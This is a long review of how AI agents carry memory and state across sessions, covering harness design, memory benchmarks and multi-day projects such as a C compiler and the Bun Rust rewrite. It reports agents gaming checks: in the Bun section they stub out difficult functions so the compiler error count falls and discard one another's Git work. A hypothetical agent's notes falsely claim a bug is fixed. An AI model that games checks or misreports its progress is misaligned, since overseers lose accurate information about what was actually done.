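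Anthropic concludes that every part of a harness reflects an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that these assumptions go out of date as models improve. A dangerous-capability test that uses a harness suited to one model can therefore mismeasure the next model's ability.

Suppose an evaluator builds a harness with context resets for Sonnet 4.5 and reuses it for Opus 4.5. At each reset, Opus 4.5 has to reconstruct the project from a file when it could have carried on. This uses up part of its budget and may lose details, so the test could understate what it can do. A harness without resets can also produce too low a score if the model, like Sonnet 4.5, stops early without them. The evaluator might then record a failure that an attacker could avoid by adding resets. The test could also overstate a model's ability if the evaluator credits the model alone with work that depended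 on a carefully tuned planner and tester.

METR (2024) recommends that evaluators use whichever version of the model and its harness performs best, and lists better management of context length as one possible improvement. But a new harness makes it harder to compare models, because if the model and the harness both change, evaluators can't tell which change raised the score. Similarly, when an engineer at Anthropic removed many parts of its harness at once, performance fell, and he couldn't tell which parts had mattered until he began removing them one by one.

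The size of these effects is still unclear. Anthropic's account relies mainly on its engineers' observations of particular runs and doesn't give success rates for the same tasks with and without resets. It is good evidence that a harness can go out of date within one model generation, but an evaluator couldn't use it to correct an old score.

### Searchable records

With a *searchable memory store*, an agent has to guess less about what later work will need, because the store can hold more than fits in the context window and the agent can retrieve pieces as it needs them.

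Anthropic's Managed Agents service applies this to the whole record of a run. In its first version, the harness, the agent's working files and the session log shared one *container*, an isolated computing environment. If the container failed, the session was lost. The engineers then separated the log, the harness and the *sandbox*, where Claude runs code and edits files, so that each can fail or change without disrupting the others. If a sandbox fails, Claude receives an error message and can request a new sandbox. Files that existed only in the old sandbox would presumably still be lost, although the log would show how Claude made them.

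Besides recovering from a crash, the harness can fetch any part of the log, for example to see what led up to a particular moment. This makes compaction much less risky, because Claude can work from a summary while the original remains available. But if the summary doesn't mention the old server's order confirmations, Claude may have no reason to search for them. Controlled tests can measure how reliably models find the right record.

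With the separation, Anthropic also moved passwords and access tokens out of the sandbox's reach, so code that Claude writes there can't read them. A resumed session can still use the accounts it needs without needing the passwords in its notes. By contrast, GTG-10007's campaign memory held stolen credentials alongside the state of each attack.

Other memory stores keep selected facts and revise them over time. Anthropic's "dreaming" process organises Claude's memories and corrects mistakes in them. OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a similarly named feature in June 2026. According to Digital Applied (2026), it draws memories from many conversations without being asked and updates them as time passes. This should reduce outdated facts, but an automatic update can also replace a correct fact with a wrong guess. Unless the store keeps the old version and its source, an agent in a later session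 may not be able to tell that anything changed.

### Waking up after a wait

The simplest way to restart an agent after a wait is a timer. A person chooses the time and writes the instruction, and the harness starts a session with that instruction at that time. Claude Code and Codex both offer timers. They work well if the person guesses correctly when there will be something to do.

An agent can also schedule its own tasks. OpenAI announced in April 2026 that Codex could do this and resume long work across sessions, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Agentic AI News*. In August, WIRED found references in Codex's code to a more ambitious Persistent mode. According to WIRED's report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), the agent would keep working until a user put it "to sleep" and would create follow-up tasks for itself across sessions.

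*Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* (2026), a blog post that examines OpenAI's published code, explains that the agent would pause between checks. Before each pause, it would record its goal, recent status, the conditions for completion and the time of the next check. It would wake at that time, look for changes, act if necessary and pause again. The instructions suggest checking every one to three minutes during active work and less often when progress is slow.

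If the website agent checked every two minutes during its five-day wait for the registrar, it would make 3,600 checks. An automatic message from the registrar would take much less computation, and OpenAI instructs the agent to use existing notifications where it can. But a notification covers only the event that somebody thought to ask about. The agent would learn that the registrar had released the web address, and not that the shop had added thirty products in the meantime.

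The four items in the record are enough to resume a simple wait, but they don't include failed attempts or the limits on what the agent may do. OpenAI's instructions separately state that Persistent mode doesn't widen the agent's permissions. The blog post still recommends adding the limits to the record, which seems sensible because a session that resumes after several days may have little other information.

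Persistent mode would also let the model choose its next task, whereas with an ordinary timer, a person chooses it. Models may not be very good at this yet. On ProAgentBench, a benchmark cited in the blog post, the best model correctly judged whether to step in and help only 64.4 percent of the time.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have released Persistent mode. The company confirmed that it was testing the feature but had no plans to launch it soon, according to Infobae's *OpenAI prepara una IA capaz de trabajar durante horas o días* (2026). On 3 September, the blog post reported that the feature was still disabled on OpenAI's servers. Later that month, OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", a product it describes as always-on agents, to one of its safety documents. It is unclear whether dots pause and wake in the same way.

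### The website move in three sessions

The website example shows how a small omission can get through several of these methods. Suppose the agent keeps a progress file. On Monday it tries the bulk export tool and finds some images missing. It spends an hour on the problem and discovers that the tool drops any image with an accented letter in its file name, without reporting an error. It switches to copying pages one at a time. On Wednesday, before the harness clears its context, it writes:

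> **4 March**
> Goal: Move 600 product pages to the new host. Keep the old site online until the owner approves the new one. Put no customer records on the test server.
> Done: 420 pages are copied and checked.
> Facts: The old server also sends the order confirmations. Set up a replacement for this before the owner cancels the server.
> Failed: The bulk export tool loses images, so copy pages one at a time.
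> Next: Copy the remaining 180 pages, then start on search.

This note is mostly good. It includes the owner's limits and the order confirmations, which are both easy to miss. But the agent left out which images the tool loses and that it does so without warning.

The second session reads the note, checks a few of the finished pages and carries on. It has no reason to use the export tool, so the omission does no harm. A week later it writes:

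> **11 March**
> Goal and limits: unchanged, see 4 March.
> Done: all 600 pages copied and checked. Search works. New server sends order confirmations (test confirmation arrived today).
> Failed: bulk export tool loses images.
> Waiting for: registrar to release the web address. Requested today, expected 16 March.
> Next: on 16 March, check for a reply. Compare the product lists on both sites, in case the shop has added anything.

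On 16 March a timer starts the third session. The registrar has released the address, and the comparison shows the thirty new products. So far the notes have worked well, and the agent has avoided relying on an old claim that all the pages were on the new site.

The agent now wonders whether the export tool still has its problem. It tries five of the new pages, and every image arrives. None of the five has an accented letter in an image's file name, but the agent doesn't know that this matters. It uses the tool for all thirty products, counts thirty new pages and writes:

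> **16 March**
> Goal and limits: unchanged, see the 4 March entry.
> Done: copied 30 new products, bringing the total to 630 pages. The bulk export tool now works, and the image problem is fixed.
> Next: ask the owner to approve the new site.

Four products, including the café table, now have no picture. The agent has also replaced an incomplete warning with a false reassurance, so a later session will probably use the tool without testing it.

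One more line in the notes on 4 March could have prevented this: "Export tool drops images with accented letters in the file name (café-table.jpg) and reports success." The agent would then have known which pages to test in the third session. Version history might not have helped, because it would show that the agent had changed its method but not necessarily why. A complete log would contain Monday's investigation, but after five successful tests the agent had little reason to look for it. Even without better notes, the agent could have caught the mistake if its task list had required it to check that every image on an old page also appeared on the new one.

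## How well do agents use stored memory in controlled tests?

The website agent used the export tool again even though its notes warned that the tool loses images. If asked, it could have said what was wrong with the tool. Answering questions about earlier sessions is therefore different from using them to act correctly, and a memory test can measure either one.

### Answering questions and acting on the answers

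Earlier tests mostly measured how well systems answered questions. In LoCoMo and LongMemEval, two of the best known, a system receives a long history of conversations and then answers questions about them.

*DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026) points out that a direct question makes a memory test easier. From "What messaging platform does the team use?", the agent can infer that a fact about platforms is stored and that it should look for it. An agent told to post an update in the team's channel has to realise for itself that it needs the fact. In one of the paper's tasks, a fictional chief executive mentions in January going to the café Blue Bottle on early mornings. The agent is later told to order a small latte for pickup because the executive is out early. It has no reason to pick Blue Bottle unless it thinks to check its memory.

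A summary can also score well on overall recall despite dropping the exact date or identifier that a later step needs, as Ding and colleagues note. The older tests have errors too. According to an audit that Rathi and colleagues cite, 99 of 1,540 LoCoMo questions had wrong reference answers, and one automated grader accepted about 63 percent of answers that were deliberately wrong but on topic.

### Projects whose goals change

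*RealMem* (Bian, Yao and colleagues, 2026) kept the question-and-answer format but placed the questions inside long projects. Language models simulated users who each ran several projects at once, drawn from eleven types such as fitness programmes, travel and software design. Software planned each project's milestones, then its events, then its sessions, and mixed the sessions of different projects. Each user had 205 sessions on average.

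The 1,415 test questions come up during the sessions, as things a user would naturally say. For example, a traveller with a twelve-day itinerary asks to add the West Coast without making the trip longer. The assistant has to find the old plan, notice the conflict and work out what to change.

Bian and colleagues tested four memory systems, with GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o-mini writing the answers. GPT-4o also graded the answers on how well they fitted the current state of the project. When GPT-4o answered from the stored memories alone, the best system, MemoryOS, scored 0.567. The grade allows partial credit, so this score is not the share of answers that were right.

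Scheduling questions were the hardest, with a best score of 0.375, although there were only 24 of them. MemoryOS also scored below 0.4 on software design, the most technical of the eleven project types. That is a bad sign for technical projects in general, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one project type in one test.

### Giving an agent the right memories

A low score could mean that the system failed to find the relevant memories or that the model couldn't use them. An *oracle condition* helps to separate these explanations by giving the model exactly the stored information that the task needs. If the model still fails, better memory would not have helped. If it succeeds, the earlier failure came from storing, finding or selecting the information.

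With oracle memories, GPT-4o's score in RealMem rose from 0.567 to 0.804, so a perfect memory system would have added roughly 0.237. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 0.490 to 0.683, which is still 0.121 below GPT-4o's. Both models had the same memories, so this remaining gap reflects how well each model used them.

The split is imprecise because an oracle also removes irrelevant text. When Bian and colleagues supplied whole past sessions instead of short memories, GPT-4o's oracle score was only 0.696. The five sessions they allowed per question didn't always cover everything relevant, but the extra text probably also made the relevant parts harder to use. Some of the 0.237 may therefore come from giving the model less to read.

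The gap is much wider in a test where agents had to act. In *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each simulated user had 25 sessions with applications for travel, shopping, messaging and so on. Most tasks required both a fact about the user and a procedure from an earlier session, and the user usually restated neither. The agent's memory and the state of the applications carried over between sessions uncorrected, so early mistakes could cause later ones.

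With oracle memory, the agent completed 83.9 percent of the tool-using sessions. It completed 22.4 percent with Claude Code's memory system and 21.5 percent with the history in its context window. With a memory manager that Qin and colleagues trained for the purpose, it completed 37.9 percent.

| Test | Model doing the tasks | With the right memories supplied | With a memory system |
|---|---|---|---|
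| Bian and colleagues: score for answers | GPT-4o | 0.804 | 0.567 (best of four) |
| Bian and colleagues: score for answers | GPT-4o-mini | 0.683 | 0.490 (best of four) |
| Qin and colleagues: tool-using sessions completed | Qwen3.7-Plus | 83.9% | 12.4–37.9% |
| Rathi and colleagues: tasks completed | GPT-5.6-Luna | 100% (by selection) | 59.2–70.7% |

Qin and colleagues used Qwen3.7-Plus for every task, so the Claude Code result reflects Claude Code's memory software and provides little evidence about the Claude models. The memory systems that needed their own language model used the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. A stronger model might have written better memories and closed part of the gap.

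The agent did far better on single steps than on whole sessions. With Claude Code's memory, it got about 72 percent of individual steps right, but a session counted as a success only if everything in it was right. An evaluator who looked only at the steps would have greatly overestimated what the agent could finish.

Rathi and colleagues used the oracle comparison to choose their tasks. They kept a task only if GPT-5.6-Luna passed it twice when given the relevant messages and failed it twice without them. Poor reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain why Luna later failed 29 to 41 percent of these tasks with various memory systems. It is harder to rule out for Claude Sonnet 5, which failed 64 to 74 percent, because Rathi and colleagues don't report how Sonnet 5 does when given the relevant messages. Choosing the tasks with Luna also probably favours Luna. Rathi and colleagues work for Mem0,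 whose memory product is in the ranking. It came first with Luna but not with Sonnet 5.

### Facts that have been replaced

Many facts in a real project change over time. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) introduces MERIT, a benchmark that tests whether agents act on the latest version of a fact. It covers customer support, IT operations and personal assistance, in sequences of four to six sessions.

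MERIT has three tiers of difficulty. In the easy tier, nothing changes between sessions. In the middle tier, the agent has to combine several facts. In the hard tier, an earlier fact changes. For example, a customer and an agent might agree on a partial refund of $40 in one session and change it to $25 in a later one (the amounts here are invented). In a third session, the customer asks the agent to pay the refund without mentioning the amount, and a program checks whether the agent issued $25.

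Mishra and Mishra guarded against agents succeeding without using memory. Their software checks that the decisive fact appears nowhere in the final session's inputs or in the starting database. They also count a success only if the agent produces the required result during that session. In early runs, some agents had paid refunds too soon, as soon as the customer agreed to them, so the later sessions looked like successes even though the agent had remembered nothing.

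They ran the hard tier with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5:

| What the agent had from earlier sessions | Success rate, lowest to highest across models and domains |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00–0.05 |
| Full transcripts | 1.00 |
| A summary, rewritten after every session | 0.80–1.00 |
| A list of facts, with new values overwriting old ones | 0.70–1.00 |
| Records found by similarity of meaning | 0.30–0.95 |

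The search did badly because it returned $40 and $25 together, with nothing to show which was newer. In the pilot with GPT-4.1-mini, the search gave the agent the latest value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30. The true figure is probably a little higher, because a person who checked a sample of 100 cases disagreed with the automatic count in seven, and in all seven the agent had used the value.

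Neither an oracle condition nor a recall test would catch this error, because an oracle would have supplied only the $25 and a recall test would have given the search full credit for finding it.

The problem seems to be smaller in newer models but not gone. In the customer-support domain, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded every time with full transcripts, summaries or the fact list, but only 75 percent of the time with search. The scores differ in steps of five percentage points, which suggests about twenty relevant tasks per condition, and so around five failures with search.

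Claude Opus 4.8 also scored 75 percent, but with full transcripts and for a different reason. It quoted the agreed amounts correctly but declined to pay without a supervisor's confirmation, because the only evidence of approval was its own earlier messages repeating what the customer had claimed. Mishra and Mishra consider this arguably correct, since a fraudster might renegotiate a refund this way. MERIT still counts it as a failure, so an evaluator who saw only the score might conclude that the model had forgotten the amounts.

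### Old history mistaken for the present

*MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on service tasks such as reservations and orders. The agent often could have checked the current situation but didn't. People wrote the 161 tasks and acted out the earlier sessions, and a language model played the user in the final one. The agent could search summaries of past sessions by topic and date. To pass, it had to leave the database in the right state, give the user a satisfactory answer and make the expected tool calls in the expected order.

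Each model tried every task three times:

| Model | Passed at least once | Passed all three times |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.3% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75.2% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 75.2% | 42.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 73.9% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 67.7% | 32.9% |

The left column matters more for projects where a failed attempt is easy to repeat, and the right column matters more where an unsupervised agent's mistakes would be hard to undo.

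Most failures were missing tool calls. Agents most often skipped calls that check something, such as a customer's membership benefits. Merin and colleagues think the agents assumed that old session history was still accurate. The website agent risked the same mistake with its note that all the pages were on the new server.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Merin and colleagues didn't include an oracle condition or report results for the same tasks without the earlier sessions, so the agents may skip checks whether or not they have a history to rely on. The scoring is also strict. GPT-5.4-mini left the database in the right state 85.7 percent of the time, so some of its failures may have come from skipping checks it didn't need.

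### When memory made things worse, and what it cost

More memory sometimes lowered performance. Mishra and Mishra combined the fact list with similarity search. On facts that had been replaced, the combination did worse than the fact list alone in all three domains of the pilot. The search brought back old values that the fact list had removed. When they made 30 percent of the stored records out of date, the combination lost another 25 percentage points.

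In Rathi and colleagues' test, the effect of adding memory depended heavily on which memory product the agent used. Supermemory reduced the success rate of an agent running GPT-5.6-Luna from 65.7 to 59.2 percent and raised the total cost from $61 to $346. With MiniMax M3, it reduced success from 26.5 to 20 percent and raised the cost from $107 to $498. But Mem0 raised MiniMax M3's success rate by 21 percentage points for about $41 extra.

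Notes from an unrelated chat can make a model's later answers worse. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested models that wrote notes after an everyday chat, for instance about organising a garage, in which the user made a passing remark suggesting that numbers or forms made them anxious. Three of the five models recorded this as a trait of the user every time, and the lowest rate was 78 percent. Later answers left out necessary information somewhat more often than in the baseline. The remark clearly caused the increase only in DeepSeek's model. For Gemini, the same chat without the remark raised the rate of such omissions from 16 to 27 percent.

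Full transcripts did best on replaced facts in MERIT, but they cost more. In the easy customer-support tasks, a session with full transcripts cost 2.7 times as much as one with no memory, compared with 1.4 times for the fact list. These costs are fractions of a cent and wouldn't deter an attacker. Length is a larger obstacle, because the full transcripts of a project much longer than MERIT's may not fit in the context window.

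### Notes that agents write for themselves

In many of these tests, separate software does much of the work of deciding what to store. Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAST-Bench*, cleared the agent's context between sessions and let it save its own memories and procedures. They ran the same tasks with the saved material available and with it blocked, so the difference shows what the material was worth. Four of the models gained as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1:

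| Model | Remembering facts | Reusing a procedure | Consulting a stored reference | Replacing outdated information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | +0.23 | +0.09 | +0.11 | +0.36 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.33 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.33 | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.18 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +0.26 | +0.05 | +0.09 | +0.12 |

The references were stored before the tasks began, so that column doesn't measure how well agents write notes. The small gains for procedures matter most for technical projects, which depend on doing many steps in the right order. It isn't clear whether the agents recorded the procedures badly, failed to follow them, or could work out most of the steps without help.

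*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao et al., 2026) tested self-written notes over a much longer run. Each of 15 models managed a fictional football club for twenty simulated years, buying players, negotiating contracts and investing in facilities. The game stopped 340 to 400 times for decisions. The agent began each stop with an empty context and could pass information to later stops only through a notebook.

All 15 models reached the end in each of three runs, while simple scripted managers dropped out early in seven of their nine runs. Claude Fable 5 scored highest among the models, at 90.9, compared with 95.5 for a script with access to information the game hides from players. Current models can evidently act coherently across hundreds of context resets, at least under these conditions.

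The game made this easier, though, by supplying the league position, the cash balance, the pending offers, recent events and the agent's last ten actions at every stop. The agent could also look up past results and transfers, so the notebook had to hold only plans and the reasons for them. The website agent's job would be much easier if the hosting company sent it a report like this every morning.

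Wang and colleagues describe two ways the notebooks failed. GPT-5.6 Sol kept adding to its notebook and deleted little, so the current situation got lost among old entries. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.7-max rewrote theirs so thoroughly every season that no plan lasted. Claude Fable 5 kept a stable outline and updated the details.

The scores support this pattern only weakly. GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth of the 15 despite its oversized notebook, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which rewrote its notes at a moderate rate, came last. Nobody ran the game without a notebook, so it is unclear how much the notes contributed.

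Good notes didn't always lead to good decisions either. In a version where the models competed with one another, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote halfway through that it should spend its idle cash on better players, and near the end that it should put its reserves into young players. It still finished with about 2.1 billion unspent.

### What the tests leave out

None of these tests includes a real wait. A tester or the software always starts the next session, so the agent never has to decide when to check for a reply. Some tasks in Qin and colleagues' test do depend on information that is months old in simulated time, and agents did worse on them. The agent with the past history in its context window used the right information 30 percentage points less often when the source was more than a week old.

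In many tests the agent also finishes storing memories before it uses any of them, so a bad note can't lead to a bad action that produces another bad note. In its user-focused tests, *Harness the Memory* (2026), a comparison of memory methods, finished writing each conversation to memory before asking any questions. Rathi and colleagues list the same separation between storing and using as a limitation of their own work. RealMem asks its questions along the way, but its conversations are fixed in advance, so a wrong answer doesn't change what happens next.

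Separate tests cover handoffs to a different model. *Handoff Debt* (2026) had a second coding agent take over a half-finished task with either the code alone, the first agent's full log or written notes. The benefit of notes varied a lot. In one set of 31 runs, where the second agent took over just after the first had reacted to a failed test, summary notes raised the number of solved tasks from six to twelve. When a Gemma model took over from a Qwen model at the same point, the number fell from twelve to ten with notes, which could easily be chance. The full log helped more consistently, so the notes probably left out things the second agent needed. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) gives different models the same history and handoff point to compare how well they take over.

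The longer tests are also easier in other ways. MERIT checks real changes to a database but lasts only a handful of sessions. RealMem has about 205 sessions per user but no tools. The football game has hundreds of stops, but the agent receives the current state of the game. A technical project of several dozen sessions, in which the agent has to preserve facts, failed attempts and limits by itself, would combine the difficulties that these tests measure separately.

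Many of the models tested are old or small. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-4.1 from early 2025, while Momento used a mini model and open models with at most 35 billion parameters. The football game used the strongest models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both since superseded. The absolute scores in RealMem and MERIT therefore probably understate what current agents can do. The gap between having the right memories and finding them remains in at least one newer model. GPT-5.6-Luna, from 2026, failed at least 29 percent of the tasks that it had passed twice when given the right messages.

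## What happens when agents work on one project for days or weeks?

Each controlled test covered part of what makes a long project hard. Since early 2026, engineers and researchers have published accounts of agents doing real technical work across many sessions. Each account covers only one or a few runs, and nobody repeated the work without the notes or without the human help. These accounts are still the best evidence on whether agents can keep a project coherent over hundreds of sessions.

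Some of these accounts give a project's length in calendar time. Others use *simulated time*, in which software moves a pretend clock forward as the agent acts, so several months can pass in a few hours. Simulated time tests whether an agent can make many connected decisions, but not whether it could cope with everything that can change during a real month, such as a password expiring or the developer retiring the model.

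### Sixteen agents and a compiler

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for the C language from scratch. He wanted it to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

Every session started in a fresh container with no memory of earlier ones. Whenever a session ended, the harness started another with the same prompt. The agents shared their code through Git, and no agent was in charge of the others. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. Carlini told the agents to keep progress files up to date, and an agent stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches.

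The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000, or about $10 per session. The finished compiler has 100,000 lines of code, about 50 per session. It can build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor and passes 99 percent of most compiler test suites. In *The Claude C Compiler*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

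Claude's compiler can't replace an ordinary one, however. The programs it produces run slowly, and it can't make one piece of startup code that Linux needs on some processors small enough. Its version is more than 60 kilobytes, and the limit is 32, so it uses GCC, an established compiler, for that piece. Carlini tried hard to fix such problems, but new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked.

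Carlini left the agents to program on their own, but he watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. When the agents reached the Linux kernel, all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini noticed that the project was stuck and reorganised the work. He had GCC compile a random selection of most of the kernel's files and left the rest to Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed, the bug was probably in the files Claude's compiler had handled, so each agent could find and fix bugs in different files.

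### A million lines in eleven days

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner created it in the Zig language and joined Anthropic when Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving all 535,496 lines to Rust, a language that rules out many memory errors before a program runs. Sumner thought a small team would need a year. With Claude, mostly a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, the move took 11 days in May 2026.

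Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust. Claude turned the conversation into a rulebook, and other agents compiled a table showing how the new code should manage each piece of memory. Later agents worked from these two files. Sumner then ran about 50 workflows, most of them loops in which one Claude wrote code, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers had separate context windows and saw the changes but not the author's reasoning. At times, 64 Claudes worked at once.

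For most of the project, software generated the list of remaining work, so no agent had to write it. In a guide to such migrations, Anthropic (2026) explains that a script checked which translated files existed on disk and queued the missing ones. Because the script rebuilt the queue every time, the work was "resumable by construction". Once all the files existed, the list came from the compiler, which reported about 16,000 errors, and then from the failing tests. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

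In Bun's 11-day Rust rewrite, the first draft took about two days and fixing the compiler errors took about 12 hours, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Most of the time therefore went into getting the drafted code to work properly, so a test that ended with the first draft would have missed most of the project.

The new version passed Bun's whole test suite before Sumner adopted it. Nineteen faults that the old version didn't have were found afterward, and the team has fixed them. Anthropic puts the cost at about $165,000 at its public prices. Claude Code has used the new version since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of this in the copy on his computer.

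Sumner monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days. About two minutes into the full translation, agents started using Git commands that hid or discarded one another's unfinished work, so he had Claude add a ban on those commands to the workflow. Later he asked for all the code to compile, and agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones that compiled but did nothing, so the error count could fall without any progress on the port. Agents were also writing long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both habits stopped within hours.

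*Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an unofficial analysis of the project's version history, attributes 88 of the more than 6,500 commits to Sumner's own computer. That count probably understates his role, because one change to a workflow's instructions could affect thousands of later commits by agents.

In a second migration described in Anthropic's guide, Mike Krieger, who co-leads the company's Labs team, moved a Python program to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. He ran the whole migration three times, discarding the code and improving the rules after each of the first two runs. The rulebook was therefore the most valuable thing he carried from one run to the next. An evaluator who measured progress by the amount of finished code would have recorded a drop to zero twice, even though the rules had improved.

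### A year with a vending machine

Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, measures how well agents handle a long job made of easy steps. An agent runs a simulated vending machine by emailing suppliers, restocking and setting prices. Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave each agent $500 and charged it $2 a day. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs took 5 to 10 hours of real time, and the longest covered more than 200 simulated days.

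In most runs the agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, roughly 20,000 words, so old events gradually dropped out of view. It could also save notes in three kinds of storage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day but never looked one up.

Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with, and every model failed in some runs.

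The breakdowns usually started the same way. A supplier's email gave a delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and tried to put them in the machine, which produced an error because the delivery came later in the day. A person would probably have checked again in the afternoon. In one run, Sonnet instead declared the business closed, then tried to report the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. After making the same mistake, o3-mini wrote about 1,300 messages describing its next action in words instead of using the tool.

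Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents broke down when their context windows filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day the agent stopped selling was only 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. On average, Sonnet's window was full by day 51, but it kept selling until day 102. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8, more than three weeks before its window would have filled. In a separate comparison using GPT-4o mini, agents with larger windows did worse.

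This is good evidence against the idea that agents fail because the window has just filled. It is weaker evidence that forgetting didn't matter, because an agent can lose information only once the window is full, and a supplier's address might not drop out until weeks later. Nine averages are also a very small sample. The logs are stronger evidence. An email about a delivery a few days away would almost certainly still have been in a window that took weeks to fill, so the agents had the information and misread it.

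The current version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In August 2026, Andon Labs had three models run competing machines, and Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because competitors take customers from one another. But Epoch AI says even the best models earn only a small fraction of what a skilled person could.

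Newer models don't always do better. In May, Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 did much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. The final balance doesn't explain why, and *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a similar test, notes that end results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. In the August competition, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. It might have lost track of the agreement or decided to break it, and the final balance would be the same in either case.

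Andon Labs has also put two agents, Luna and Mona, in charge of physical shops, where a delivery takes days of real time. Distill Intelligence, a site that tracks company news, reports that Mona has made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales. Without knowing how long the run lasted and how much humans helped, we can't tell much from this figure about how well the agent kept track of its work.

### Six days of research

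In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) chose work that was much harder to check. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was whether developers can break a language model's personality into separately adjustable traits. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data.

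Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, separate credits for experiments and full internet access. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in OpenClaw, an open-source harness, with project files, a research log and other agents to help it. The researchers stepped in three times, to fix a bug in OpenClaw, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day and to ask for clearer writing.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented computers that kept crashing, and produced two complete papers. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

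Both agents started with sensible ideas but gave up on the best ones too soon. One planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, based on weak experiments. It then argued that no method of the kind it was looking for could work, and spent the remaining days supporting that conclusion. Neither agent used half of its $3,000.

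Feedback didn't fix the projects. Each agent could send its draft to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, but they needed to start again.

The AI Village is a long-running public experiment in which AI agents work together on open-ended goals. In one project, the agents further trained an existing language model. Kirgis and colleagues note that poor choice of data was a main cause of failure in that project, as it was in their own runs.

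### Comparing the runs

| Project | Time and scale | Where the state was | Human help | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 2 weeks, 16 agents, nearly 2,000 sessions | Git, task claims, progress files, tests | Designed the tests and reorganised the work | Builds Linux, with important gaps | Just under $20,000 |
| Bun | 11 days, about 50 workflows, up to 64 agents at once | Rulebook, files on disk, error lists, tests | One expert monitored most of the run | In use; 19 faults found later and fixed | About $165,000 |
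| Vending-Bench (2025) | Months of simulated time in 5–10 hours, one main agent | Recent history and optional notes | None during a run | Some profits, frequent breakdowns | Not reported |
| Research papers | 6 days, one lead agent per paper | Project files and a research log | Three interventions | Both rejected | Less than half of $3,000 each, plus computing for experiments |

The two software projects succeeded and the research projects failed, although the compiler team used an older model than the researchers did. This is probably because an agent starting a new session on a software project could quickly check the state of the work. Compiling the code, for example, shows its current errors, while notes may be out of date.

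An agent can recover only part of a project's state from automatic tests. Carlini's agents still kept lists of failed approaches, and Sumner had to ban certain Git commands in the instructions. Neither software project depended much on outside events, so it remains unclear whether automatic tests can help an agent that has to wait a long time for one.

A bad test can also send every later session in the wrong direction. Carlini found that the tests had to be nearly perfect, because the agents would otherwise solve the wrong problem. For example, a new session that relied only on the compiler would have counted Bun's empty functions as finished work.

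It also matters who runs the check and whether the agent can tell from the result what to do next. In Vending-Bench, the agent could check its stock at any time, but in the typical breakdown it didn't check again later in the day. In the Bun project, scripts ran the compiler and gave the agents the errors. The research agents received regular and apparently accurate criticism, but an agent can't tell from "this paper isn't good enough" what to try next, whereas a compiler error usually includes the file and line.

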